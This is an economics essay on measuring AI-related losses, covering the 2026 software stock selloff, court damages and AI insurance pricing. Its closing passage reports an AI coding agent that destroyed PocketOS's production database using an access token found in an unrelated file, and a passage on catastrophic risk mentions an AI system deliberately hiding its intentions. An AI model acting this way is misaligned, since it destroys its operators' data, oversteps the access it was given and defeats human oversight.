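In early February 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced a tool that reviews contracts and handles other routine legal work. Shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell, and the selling spread to software companies as investors worried that customers would replace paid software with AI.

Published totals for this episode differ by a factor of five. Axios' *AI wiped out $400 billion this week* (2026) gives the lowest. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported $611 billion for the week, across 164 companies that included asset managers and other financial firms. On February 5, before US trading opened, The Star's *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026) reported a loss of more than $800 billion over six trading days for the software companies in the S&P 500. Later that day, after further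 falls, Singh and Ahmed, reporting for Reuters, put the loss at about $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) quoted J.P. Morgan's figure of about $2 trillion for software companies. The totals cover different companies and dates, and none measures damage.

A fall in a company's market value can reflect a combination of lower expected profits, gains to buyers and a change in sentiment. Suppose a software company earns $5 billion a year, and investors value it at $100 billion because they require a 5% annual return. After a rival AI product appears, they expect profits of $4.5 billion a year and require a return of about 6.1%, so the company's value drops to about $74 billion.

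| Reason for the fall | Fall in value | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay $0.4 billion a year less | $8 billion | None, since customers gain as much |
| The company spends $0.1 billion a year more on keeping customers | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Investors require a higher return | $16 billion | None directly |
| Total | $26 billion | $2 billion |

The real evidence suggests that sentiment played a large part, though it doesn't allow such a neat division. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) found that investors had marked down the whole software industry, with little distinction between companies. Forecasts of software companies' short-term earnings rose during February. The market strategist Ed Yardeni, quoted by Fortune, said that investors had cut what they would pay per dollar of earnings before anyone knew how useful the new tools were.

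But short-term forecasts are limited evidence. At a 5% discount rate, the next two years of profits make up only about 9% of the value of a company with steady earnings, and the fear was about profits after that.

*US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that the S&P 500's software and services index fell by more than 26% between late January and April but was up 5% for the year by October 6. Over the same months, analysts raised their forecast for 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, so the rebound was partly a response to good results and not only a return of confidence. But Bu Shuqing (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that in September the tax software company Intuit was still down 48% for the year and Monday.com, which sells project management software, was down 35%. Investors evidently still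 expect those two companies to lose business. If they do, most of what they lose will go to their customers or to other suppliers.

Investor sentiment can still cause a loss to society if it cuts off finance to sound businesses. BIS (2026), the organisation of central banks, reports that at the end of 2025 private lenders had over $500 billion in loans to companies that sell software by subscription, or 19% of their direct lending. Shares in a group of listed lenders fell by about 10% as software shares dropped, and the lenders with the most software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with the least. Society bears a cost when a software company has to cancel a good project because its lender has run short of money. To measure that cost, an analyst would need to count the cancelled projects, because the fall in share prices doesn't show how many there were.

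### Should analysts ignore transfers?

Subtracting every gain from every loss gives odd results when the gain comes from a crime. For example, a $1,000 theft would count as no loss to society, because the thief gains what the victim loses.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that theft uses up resources even though the stolen money does not disappear, because thieves put time and equipment into stealing and other people spend money on locks. If fraudsters put $9 million worth of work into taking $15 million, and their targets spend another $10 million on checking payments, the social cost is $19 million, more than the amount stolen. Where many criminals compete for the same victims, they may keep adding effort until its cost nearly equals what they take. The sum stolen is then a fair estimate of the value of the effort wasted on stealing it.

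The estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage described earlier includes about $200 billion that individuals lost, most of which went to criminals. Estimating the social cost would require subtracting these transfers and adding what the criminals spent on committing the crimes. Because nobody has measured that spending well, leaving the $200 billion in may be less misleading than taking it out.

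The $15 million at Vendor went to people who had done nothing to get it, so it is reasonable to treat the first incident as a pure transfer. If word spreads that the agent sends money to the wrong accounts, people will start looking for ways to make it do so.

Some economists would give no weight to money that a person has no right to keep. Leaving out the strangers' $15 million gain for that reason raises the social cost to $95 million. A government that wants to measure the cost to its own country should also use $95 million if the strangers all live abroad.

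Even a legal transfer can matter, because it changes who bears the harm. The $36 million that moved to the customers' rivals nets to zero if a dollar is worth the same to both groups. But if the customers are small shops, the rivals are large chains, and a dollar matters twice as much to a small shop's owner, the shops' loss counts as $72 million against the chains' gain of $36 million. A shop that goes bankrupt also imposes costs on its staff and creditors, and the chain's gain does not compensate them. The weights are a matter of judgement, so it is better to report transfers on a separate line than to hide a weight in the total.

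The rule is least suitable for deciding what a victim should receive. A customer's claim against Vendor depends on what that customer lost, and a competitor's gains do not reduce it. In some cases, such as copyright, a court can also take away what the wrongdoer gained. If Vendor had to pay only the social cost of $80 million, its customers would still be $51 million short, because strangers had kept their money and competitors had made the sales they lost.

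## Which measures courts use, and which would deter harm

Courts award money to compensate victims and to deter harm, and these purposes call for different sums. Putting the customers of Vendor, the supplier in the invented incident, back where they would have been would take $131 million. To take enough care, a company needs to expect to pay for the harm it does to society as a whole, which was $80 million in this incident. Judges rarely award exactly either sum, because the legal measures they apply correspond to several different economic quantities.

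### Compensation and its limits

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$650.88 in damages because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The sum was the difference between the fare he had paid and the discounted one, which is a private loss measured against a scenario in which the chatbot gave correct advice.

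The same logic applies to lost profits. One of Vendor's customers could claim its 40% margin on the sales it never recaptured, but not the full price of those sales. US courts also generally require the customer to prove the amount with "reasonable certainty", which is much easier for a shop with years of sales records than for a new business.

For injuries, courts add up medical bills, lost earnings and an amount for pain. After a death, most US states compensate the survivors for what they have lost, but not for the value of the life to the victim. If an AI system kills somebody with no dependants, its maker may therefore owe far less than the $14.2 million that US transport analysts would count for the death. A jury can also award well over that amount, as the Tesla verdict shows.

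Limits on claims for purely financial loss leave a larger gap. Someone who has suffered no injury or property damage usually can't sue a careless stranger for lost money, and the parties to a contract generally have to rely on its terms. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. Delta Air Lines said it had lost $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said in August 2024 that its contract with Delta limited any claim to "single-digit millions". In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and the cap might not apply to those claims if Delta can prove them.

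The legal scholar William Bishop defended these limits in 1982, arguing that much purely financial loss is a transfer, like the $36 million in margin that Vendor's customers lost to their rivals. But the limits also block claims for the $20 million in margin that customers lost and nobody gained, and often for repair bills. If Vendor's contracts capped its liability at $20,000 per customer, its 1,000 customers could recover at most $20 million in total, a quarter of the social cost.

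### A fixed price per book

Where losses are hard to prove, a legislature can set damages in advance. US copyright law normally sets a minimum of $750 per work, which can fall to $200 if the copier had no reason to know it was infringing, and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These statutory damages shaped the settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

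$1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 = $3,109 per work

The lawyers' fees are $101.6 million, and other costs could take about $21 million more. That leaves roughly $2,855 per work, before interest. The money goes only to claimed works, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of them. If nobody claims the rest, the payment will be about $3,127 per claimed work, shared between the author and publisher where both hold rights.

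| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

About 20 objectors considered the settlement too low, and most of them could cite the last row. The court answered that the authors might have lost at trial, and that a multibillion-dollar verdict could have exceeded constitutional limits on awards. Courthouse News quotes the judge who gave preliminary approval as saying, "I don't see how you can get a better deal."

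None of the four totals measures what the authors lost. In June 2025 the same judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the natural counterfactual is that Anthropic bought the books. At an assumed $20 a copy, sales of the works in the settlement would have brought in less than $10 million. A licence to train on them would have cost much more. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins reportedly licensed books to an AI company for $5,000 each. But under the ruling, Anthropic did not need a licence for books it had bought.

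The settlement looks generous as compensation, then, but it may not deter piracy. A large company has as much reason as a small one to avoid an expense that exceeds what it saves, so the settlement should be compared with what Anthropic saved, rather than with the company's size, as a comment in *Federal Judge Approves Landmark $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* does in calling the sum "close to a rounding error" for a company like Anthropic. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies, which would have cost about $140 million to buy at $20 each. The settlement was more than ten times as much, so on those figures piracy would have paid off only if the chance of having to settle was below about 9%. But the $140 million may understate what Anthropic gained, because downloading also saved time, and a few months' lead over other AI developers could be worth more than $1.5 billion.

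### Taking back the gain

Some objectors wanted the court to make Anthropic delete its models. The court said this went beyond the settlement, which requires only the destruction of the pirated files. Anthropic had also stated that none of its commercial models were trained on those files. The objectors' request reflected a different measure, disgorgement, under which wrongdoers give up what they gained, regardless of how much the victim lost.

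Elon Musk relied on disgorgement when he sued OpenAI. He had given it about $38 million when it was a non-profit, and he accused its leaders of betraying that purpose for profit. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), he sought $65.5–109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3–25.1 billion from Microsoft, which he accused of helping. Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines* sets out the steps that his expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, followed for OpenAI:

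wrongful gain = value of the for-profit company × non-profit's stake × share due to Musk

Wazzan put the last factor at 50–75%. In October 2025 OpenAI was worth $500 billion and the non-profit owned about 26% of it, so 50% of the non-profit's stake comes to $65 billion, close to the lower claim. At 75%, the upper claim implies a stake worth about $146 billion.

Nearly all of the dispute was about that percentage. The court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists four grounds for it: Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018, the stake the founders proposed for him in 2017, his stake in his own AI company xAI, and his contributions other than money. The defendants objected that no formula connected these grounds to the percentage. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) objects that Wazzan used Musk's large stake in xAI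 and ignored smaller ones, such as his stake in Tesla. When asked how much of the range was due to the donations alone, Wazzan said he hadn't "parsed it out".

This is a serious weakness, because every percentage point was worth at least $1.3 billion, or 34 times what Musk had donated. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless admitted the evidence. She held that Wazzan had explained his reasoning well enough for a jury to weigh it, and that a damages expert may assume the defendant is liable and leave others to prove it. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reports that she called his analysis "not particularly persuasive" at the hearing.

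OpenAI argued that Musk should get back no more than he gave. Even with ten years of simple interest at 7%, his $38 million would grow to only about $65 million, a thousandth of his lower claim against the company. No court has chosen between these approaches. On May 18, 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that a second phase, on the amount of any award, had begun but will not continue. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*.

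OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) indicates that, by the time of the trial, Musk was asking for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. An award would then mostly have transferred money from the company's other investors to the non-profit.

Disgorgement suits deliberate wrongs such as a breach of trust, because it removes the motive and doesn't require a court to put a value on the harm. It works badly for carelessness. If Vendor saved $1 million by skipping a test and the failure cost society $80 million, giving up the $1 million would leave Vendor no worse off than if it had run the test.

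### What investors can recover

Shareholders who sue over false claims about AI face a similar problem of attribution. Their damages depend on price inflation, the amount by which a falsehood raised the price of each share:

damages per share = inflation at purchase − inflation at sale

In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), investors said Dura had misled them about the prospects of an asthma device. They argued that paying an inflated price was itself the loss. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a buyer who overpays owns a share that can still be resold at the same inflated price. Investors must show that they lost money because the truth came out, rather than because of a weak economy or other bad news about the company. The big fall in Dura's share price had followed a warning about drug sales. When the company later revealed that regulators would not approve the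 device, the price dipped but almost fully recovered within a week.

Suppose Vendor has 500 million shares worth $100 each, and that it added $400 million to its market value by exaggerating how reliable its agent was. Each share's price was therefore inflated by $0.80. An investor who bought during the deception and held until the failure lost $0.80 per share, while one who sold before the failure recovered the overpayment from the next buyer. If investors bought 150 million shares during the deception and still held them when the truth came out, the damages are $120 million.

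| What counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Whole fall in market value | $2 billion |
| Fall after removing the market's effect | $1.4 billion |
| Part due to the exaggeration | $400 million |
| Part on shares bought during the deception and still held | $120 million |

In a real case, the investors' expert would probably treat the whole abnormal fall of $2.80 per share as inflation and claim $420 million. Vendor's expert would reply that most of the fall was a reaction to the failure itself. US law also limits damages using the average share price over the 90 days after the truth emerges, so a quick recovery in the price can reduce the claim.

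Shareholders who sued Apple in June 2025 said it had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to Siri, its voice assistant. News reports noted that Apple had lost about $900 billion in market value since its peak the previous December. But Apple lost more than $300 billion on a single day in April, after President Trump announced new tariffs. Apple had disclosed the Siri delay on Friday, March 7, and its shares fell 4.8% the following Monday, when the S&P 500 fell 2.7%. Assuming Apple's shares move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, the abnormal return, the part not explained by the market, was about −1.6%, or $58 billion. That is 6% of the $900 billion and well within Apple's normal daily variation. Only investors who had bought shares during the alleged deception could claim any of it.

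Loss causation can remain in dispute even after a verdict. A jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 by threatening to abandon his purchase of the company. The alleged victims had sold their shares for too little rather than paid too much for them. The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026) reports his argument on appeal that the shareholders never proved his announcement caused the share price to fall on May 13, 2022.

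Regulators have brought few cases of this kind against listed companies. *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports 23 AI-related actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission in federal court since 2000. Only three were against public companies, all small. The number of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI in their annual reports rose from 55 in 2019 to 444 in 2024, which gives investors many more statements to sue over.

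#### Do shareholders pay themselves?

The company normally pays the damages, so its current shareholders bear the cost. A fund that owns 1% of Vendor and also bought 1% of the affected shares would be owed $1.2 million, but its stake in Vendor would lose $1.2 million in value. If lawyers keep a quarter of the award, the award leaves the fund $300,000 worse off. The people who sold at the inflated price keep their gains. Insurance doesn't change this much, because the company pays the premiums.

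The legal scholar John Coffee accepted most of this objection in 2006 and argued that such suits have to be justified by deterrence. If lying makes a company less valuable, its shareholders have a reason to supervise its managers, even when the money only circulates among shareholders. But the managers who made the false statements seldom pay anything themselves. Coffee wanted them to bear more of the liability, which is sensible, since a $5 million personal bill is likely to worry an executive more than a $120 million bill for the company.

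### Dividing the harm by the chance of liability

Many companies that cause harm never pay for it, because victims don't sue, can't prove what happened or never find out. The standard economic correction is

damages = social harm ÷ chance of being held liable

If Vendor has a 50% chance of being held liable for an $80 million failure, the right award is $160 million. Suppose a $50 million test would have prevented the failure. Society should want Vendor to run it, because it costs less than the harm. But with damages of $80 million, Vendor expects to pay only $40 million, so it saves money by skipping the test. With damages of $160 million, it expects to pay $80 million, so it runs the test.

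The result depends heavily on the probability of liability, which nobody observes. If that probability were 25%, the award should be $320 million. The rule also treats damages as the only penalty, so it sets the award too high when a company has already lost business over the incident, as Vendor may have.

In US courts, punitive damages could supply the extra $80 million. However, juries award them for outrageous conduct, and a company can have a low chance of being caught without behaving outrageously. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times compensation bring the total to ten times the harm, which corrects for a chance of liability as low as 10%. The chance may be well below that for a biased hiring system whose rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down.

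Regulators can fine companies for harms that nobody sues over, but the size of a fine often depends on something other than the harm. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company agreed to pay federal and state authorities about $2.1 million in total, mainly for incomplete or misleading reports about the crash. Those payments were for the governance failure, and Cruise settled the injured woman's civil claim separately, reportedly for $8–12 million. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Linking the maximum to turnover allows fines that are not trivial for a large company, but it also means that two companies that do the same damage can face very different maximums.

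#### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A larger award has no effect if the company can't pay it. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. But the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $1 million, however large the award. A $2 million safeguard that removes the whole risk would save society far more than it costs, but the start-up would spend more on it than it would save in expected liability.

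Large developers may also be unable to buy enough insurance for the harm they cause. Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of insurers. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money even for ordinary lawsuits because they can't buy enough cover, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). Compulsory insurance and public backstops are attempts to close this gap without relying on the courts.

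### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should use punitive damages to address harms that would be too large for anyone to pay. If an AI system causes a smaller, compensable harm, and the same conduct also created a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add damages for that risk. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or stop the courts from collecting.

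Suppose that releasing an agent creates a 1% chance of an $80 million failure like Vendor's. The same flaw also creates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At $14.2 million per life, the disaster would cost $14.2 trillion, so the expected cost is $14.2 million. A court can collect that amount only if the smaller failure happens, so it divides by the probability of that failure:

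punitive damages = $14.2 million ÷ 1% = $1.42 billion

The developer faces a 1% chance of paying $1.42 billion, so its expected payment is $14.2 million, the full cost of the risk it imposed on everyone else. A $5 million safeguard that removes the catastrophic risk is now worth buying.

The award is hard to set because nobody knows the probability of the disaster. If it is one in ten million, the award should be $142 million, and if it is one in 100,000, the award should be $14.2 billion. Two juries could easily differ by that much after hearing the same experts. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such judgements, and that liability gives developers, who know most about their systems, a reason to make them carefully. He is right that ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is probably a bad estimate. But developers can respond sensibly only to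 a penalty they can roughly predict, so courts would need a common method for estimating these risks before the proposal could work as intended.

The proposal also works only if a smaller accident comes first. If a system behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, courts have no earlier case in which to charge for the risk. Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with such dangers. Smaller failures would probably precede some catastrophes, because a developer that tests badly is likely to have both, but a system that deliberately hid its intentions might give no warning.

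Current law is a further obstacle, because courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil would remove that requirement, by legislation if necessary. The $1.42 billion is also nearly 18 times the $80 million harm, well above a single-digit multiple. Defenders could point to a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a much higher multiple, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. But today's court is very unlikely to treat a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as comparable.

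A company that faces $1.5 billion in damages for a failure has a much stronger reason to conceal it than one that faces $80 million. The proposal would therefore need heavy penalties for concealment, or it could suppress the information about near misses that regulators most need.

### When one payment can't do both jobs

Fully compensating Vendor's customers would take $131 million regardless of their chance of winning, but the award that would best deter Vendor depends on that chance.

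| Chance that Vendor is held liable | Award that deters | Difference from customers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million | $51 million too little |
| 61% | $131 million | None |
| 50% | $160 million | $29 million too much |
| 10% | $800 million | $669 million too much |

When the award needed to deter harm exceeds the victims' losses, a court can both compensate and deter by paying victims what they lost and sending the rest elsewhere. Oregon and Georgia already take a share of some punitive damages. Diverting the excess also weakens the incentive to sue for a windfall, but it may make lawyers less willing to take difficult cases.

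When liability is nearly certain, the conflict is harder to resolve. If Vendor must pay the full $131 million, it will spend up to that amount to prevent a failure that costs society $80 million. Buying a $100 million safeguard would then waste $20 million. If Vendor pays only $80 million, its customers bear losses they did nothing to cause.

The lower figure may be acceptable for business customers, because they can negotiate a liability cap in return for a lower price and buy their own insurance. A pedestrian or someone whose face appears in a fake image has no such opportunity. These strangers should get full compensation, even if that risks making companies somewhat too cautious. Courts also most need to add a deterrent in these cases, since a company may lose few customers by hurting strangers.

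## Which measures insurers can price

Insurers cannot use some of the measures that courts, investors and economists use, because an insurer has to set a price before a loss occurs and promise to pay if it does, whereas a court values a loss that has already happened.

### What makes a loss insurable

An ordinary policy needs a defined trigger, meaning an event that both sides can recognise, such as a fire or an outage of more than 12 hours. It also needs a loss amount the insurer can verify from invoices, sales records or a court judgment. The payment must not exceed the loss, because a shop owner who could collect $2 million for a $1 million fire would have a reason to start one.

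Parametric policies relax the second requirement. The insurer pays a fixed sum when a specified event occurs, such as a six-hour cloud service failure, without checking what the customer lost. The money arrives quickly, but it may be far more or far less than the actual loss.

Insurers generally pay for private losses, including transfers such as the $36 million in margin that Vendor's customers lost to rivals when its AI agent failed. Total insurance claims therefore do not measure the cost to society, even if every victim is fully insured.

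### Who would pay for Vendor's failure

In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Vendor's failure combines the last two. AXA XL and S-RM explain that each loss involves different policies but do not specify which, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*. The table shows what each kind of policy would typically pay, before deductibles (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays) and policy limits.

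| Policy | Who holds it | What it would typically cover | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, with business interruption | Customers | Repairs, and margin on lost sales after a waiting period | $102 million |
| Crime | Customers | Wrong payments, if a criminal caused them | Probably nothing |
| Technology liability | Vendor | What Vendor legally owes its customers | Up to $131 million |
| AI performance | Vendor | What Vendor promised to pay if the agent underperformed | Depends on the promise |
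| Directors' and officers' (D&O) liability | Vendor and its managers | Damages for misleading investors | $120 million if Vendor exaggerated |

The first amount includes the $60 million repair bill and three-quarters of the $56 million in lost margin. Business-interruption policies usually exclude the first hours of a failure, and a 12-hour waiting period removes a quarter of a two-day failure. If every customer lost the same amount and had a $50,000 deductible, the payment would fall from $102,000 to $52,000 each, or $52 million in total. That is 40% of the customers' $131 million private loss.

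Even this assumes that the failure counts as an interruption. An agent that stops working clearly meets the definition, but one that keeps running and makes mistakes may not. Vendor outages and models that fail over time are among the gaps in cover that a policyholders' lawyer describes to Zorz (2026), in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*

The crime policy would probably pay nothing because the agent sent the money to strangers by mistake. If a fraudster had tricked the agent, the insurer might owe the $15 million that customers never recovered.

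Vendor's liability insurer pays only what Vendor legally owes, which would be at most $20 million under the contractual cap discussed earlier. An AI performance policy avoids some disputes about fault. Vendor might guarantee that its agent completes 99% of a set of tasks correctly, and the insurer would cover the compensation Vendor owes if the agent falls short. The trigger is easy to check, but the promised compensation may be much less than the sales customers lost.

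Adding the amounts in the table could count the same loss twice. An insurer that has paid a customer can usually take over that customer's claim against Vendor, so Vendor's insurer may reimburse the customers' insurers.

None of these policies covers the estimated $1.4 billion fall in Vendor's market value. Shareholders, not the company, bore that loss, and an event study can't measure it precisely enough for a claim. If managers could claim on insurance whenever the share price fell, they would also have less reason to prevent a fall. D&O insurers cover only the smaller sum that investors can prove they lost because of a false statement. Investors can protect themselves against a fall from any cause by buying a put option, the right to sell shares at a fixed price.

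### Frequency, severity and the long tail

Insurers usually calculate an expected loss for a whole group of customers, from the number of claims (frequency) and their average size (severity):

expected claims = frequency × average severity

Suppose 1,000 similar companies each have a 2% chance of a claim this year, and the average claim is $500,000. The insurer expects 20 claims costing $10 million in total, or $10,000 per company. To set the premium, it adds its expenses and a charge for the capital it needs to survive a bad year.

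This works well for car repairs, where no single claim can move the average much. It works badly when a few enormous losses account for most of the total, as they do in cybercrime and probably will with AI. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. For losses of at least $1 million,

chance that a loss exceeds x = ($1 million ÷ x)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. When a is 1.2, about one loss in 250 exceeds $100 million. When it is 1.05, about one in 126 does. The average loss is

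average loss = $1 million × a ÷ (a − 1)

which gives $6 million for the first exponent and $21 million for the second. If the insurer pays no more than C million dollars per loss, the average payment is

average payment = $1 million × [1 + (1 − C^(1 − a)) ÷ (a − 1)]

| Exponent | Average loss | Average payment with a $100 million limit | Average amount above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
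| 1.05 | $21 million | $5.1 million | $15.9 million |
| 1 | Infinite | $5.6 million | Infinite |

Changing the exponent from 1.2 to 1.05 makes the average loss 3.5 times as large but raises the average payment by only 27%. In the last row, the average payment is $1 million × (1 + ln C). The average loss in that row is infinite, so however many losses an analyst records, a larger one will eventually pull the recorded average up again.

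An insurer could not easily tell these cases apart. The standard error of an estimated exponent a is roughly a ÷ √n, where n is the number of recorded losses. With 100 losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% interval is about 0.96 to 1.44, so the true average loss could be anywhere from about $3.3 million to infinite. With the $100 million limit, the average payment is between $3.0 million and $6.1 million over the same interval. An insurer can cover an error of that size by adding a generous margin to the premium, but no margin would make unlimited coverage safe.

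Policy limits therefore let insurers price a loss that nobody understands very well, but they don't make the loss any smaller. The policyholder, the victims or the government still bears the part above $100 million, which is a third of the average loss with the first exponent and three-quarters with the second.

### When every customer claims at once

A limit on each policy gives an insurer little protection if thousands of policyholders claim together. Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 of Vendor's customers, and each has a 1% chance of a $52,000 claim in a given year. The expected total is $520,000 a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. If the claims all depend on one agent, the insurer will typically go many years without a claim and then owe $52 million at once, 100 times the yearly average.

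Xu and colleagues, who propose a way to price insurance for AI agents, give a formula for the risk that remains however many customers an insurer signs up. The variance of the average claim approaches

q × (1 − q) × (average claim in a common failure − average claim otherwise)²

where q is the probability of the common failure. For Vendor's customers, the standard deviation never drops below about $5,200 per customer, ten times the expected claim of $520. An insurer can cover customers of several AI suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers don't build on the same underlying model.

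A single court ruling can also cause many claims at once. RAND's researchers warn of a "legal shock", in which a ruling makes a common AI practice unlawful years after hundreds of companies adopted it. Insurers would then face claims on policies they sold before anyone knew the practice was risky.

### What the loss data of 2026 contain

Insurers would ideally set prices from thousands of claims, each with a date, a cause and a paid amount. Allianz Commercial's *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments* (November 2026) explains why such records are scarce. AI ranked second in the company's 2026 survey of business risks, up from tenth the year before, but it would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. The press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), attributes part of the gap to how claims are classified, because insurers may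 record a loss that involves AI as a cyber, crime, product liability or D&O claim.

Allianz sorts AI losses into four types. In a direct loss, an AI system's mistake causes the harm. An AI-related loss comes from surrounding business or legal problems, such as exaggerated claims about a product. AI-accelerated losses include deepfake fraud. In an AI-dependency loss, something else fails, but the company's reliance on AI makes the damage worse. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a retailer that used AI to forecast and to run its warehouses. When the underlying platform failed, staff switched to paper and picked the wrong products. Allianz's Michael Daum attributes more of that loss to the retailer's dependence on AI than to the outage.

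That attribution assumes that, without AI, the retailer would have had a good manual backup. If it would instead have run a non-AI warehouse on the same platform, the outage might have done just as much damage. Two insurers could easily assign the same claim to different types.

Allianz is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including cases over vehicle crashes and misleading statements to investors. The press release puts the possible total for the insurance industry at about $100 million, but Hinton gives that figure for each case. The company's wording, "total insurance industry losses", suggests that $100 million is the total. Either way, the figure is a forecast for unfinished cases rather than a sum insurers have paid.

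Counts of incidents and lawsuits are rising faster than paid claims. The press release cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, although more reporting could explain some of the increase. AI-related securities class actions in the US rose from seven in 2023 to 16 in 2025, and investors filed another 22 in the first eight months of 2026. These lawsuits are better evidence for pricing than incident counts because most of those that succeed end in a court award or settlement with a dollar amount.

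*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 RAND report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, contains the largest recent comparison of incidents with lawsuits. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, gives the report's main counts from two public databases on generative AI.

| | Total | Largest category | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
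| Public incidents | 713 | 599 involve misinformation or deepfakes (84%) | 114 |
| Lawsuits | 249 | 150 concern intellectual property or improper training (60%) | 99 |

AI incidents and AI lawsuits barely overlap. Many victims of a deepfake can't identify anyone worth suing, while a publisher can sue an AI developer over its training data even if the model works perfectly. An insurer would expect mostly fake images if it priced cover from the incidents and mostly copyright claims if it used the lawsuits, so neither is much help in pricing a failure like Vendor's.

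The other 114 incidents are more relevant, but that is hardly more than the 100 losses that couldn't determine the exponent in the earlier example, and incident records seldom give a reliable amount. The databases also don't show how many companies used the system without trouble, which an insurer needs to know to estimate frequency. Ten failures among 1,000 companies imply a frequency of 1%, while ten among a million imply 0.001%. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four measures to improve the market, including a federal incident database. The database would help most if it also recorded how widely companies use each kind of system.

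### Exclusions, silence and a deleted database

An insurer that can't estimate a risk can refuse to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Romanosky and Robinson have no data on how many insurers have adopted the exclusions, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many policies exclude AI.

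The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for some specialty policies. It applies to claims over the use and development of AI, staff training, suppliers and what a company tells the public about its AI. If Vendor's D&O policy had this exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay the $120 million that investors might win over exaggerated statements about its AI.

Other insurers offer explicit cover. According to Hinton, Munich Re insures against underperforming models, invented answers, bias and privacy violations. Coalition covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes. Coalition's policy would not have helped with Vendor's wrong payments, because no fraudster instructed the agent.

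Most insurers neither cover nor exclude AI by name. Romanosky and Robinson conclude that this silence keeps payment possible but makes disputes more likely. They searched policies filed with state regulators and counted insurers as silent when they found neither cover nor an exclusion. Insurers often cover unusual risks outside the market for filed policies, so the researchers may have missed exclusions and special cover there. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes insurers' exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced, meaning they may owe claims for which they charged no premium.

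A case cited by Xu and colleagues shows what the parties could argue about. In 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to destroy the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The hosting provider later recovered the data, but even a temporary loss can leave a company with a repair bill, lost business and angry customers.

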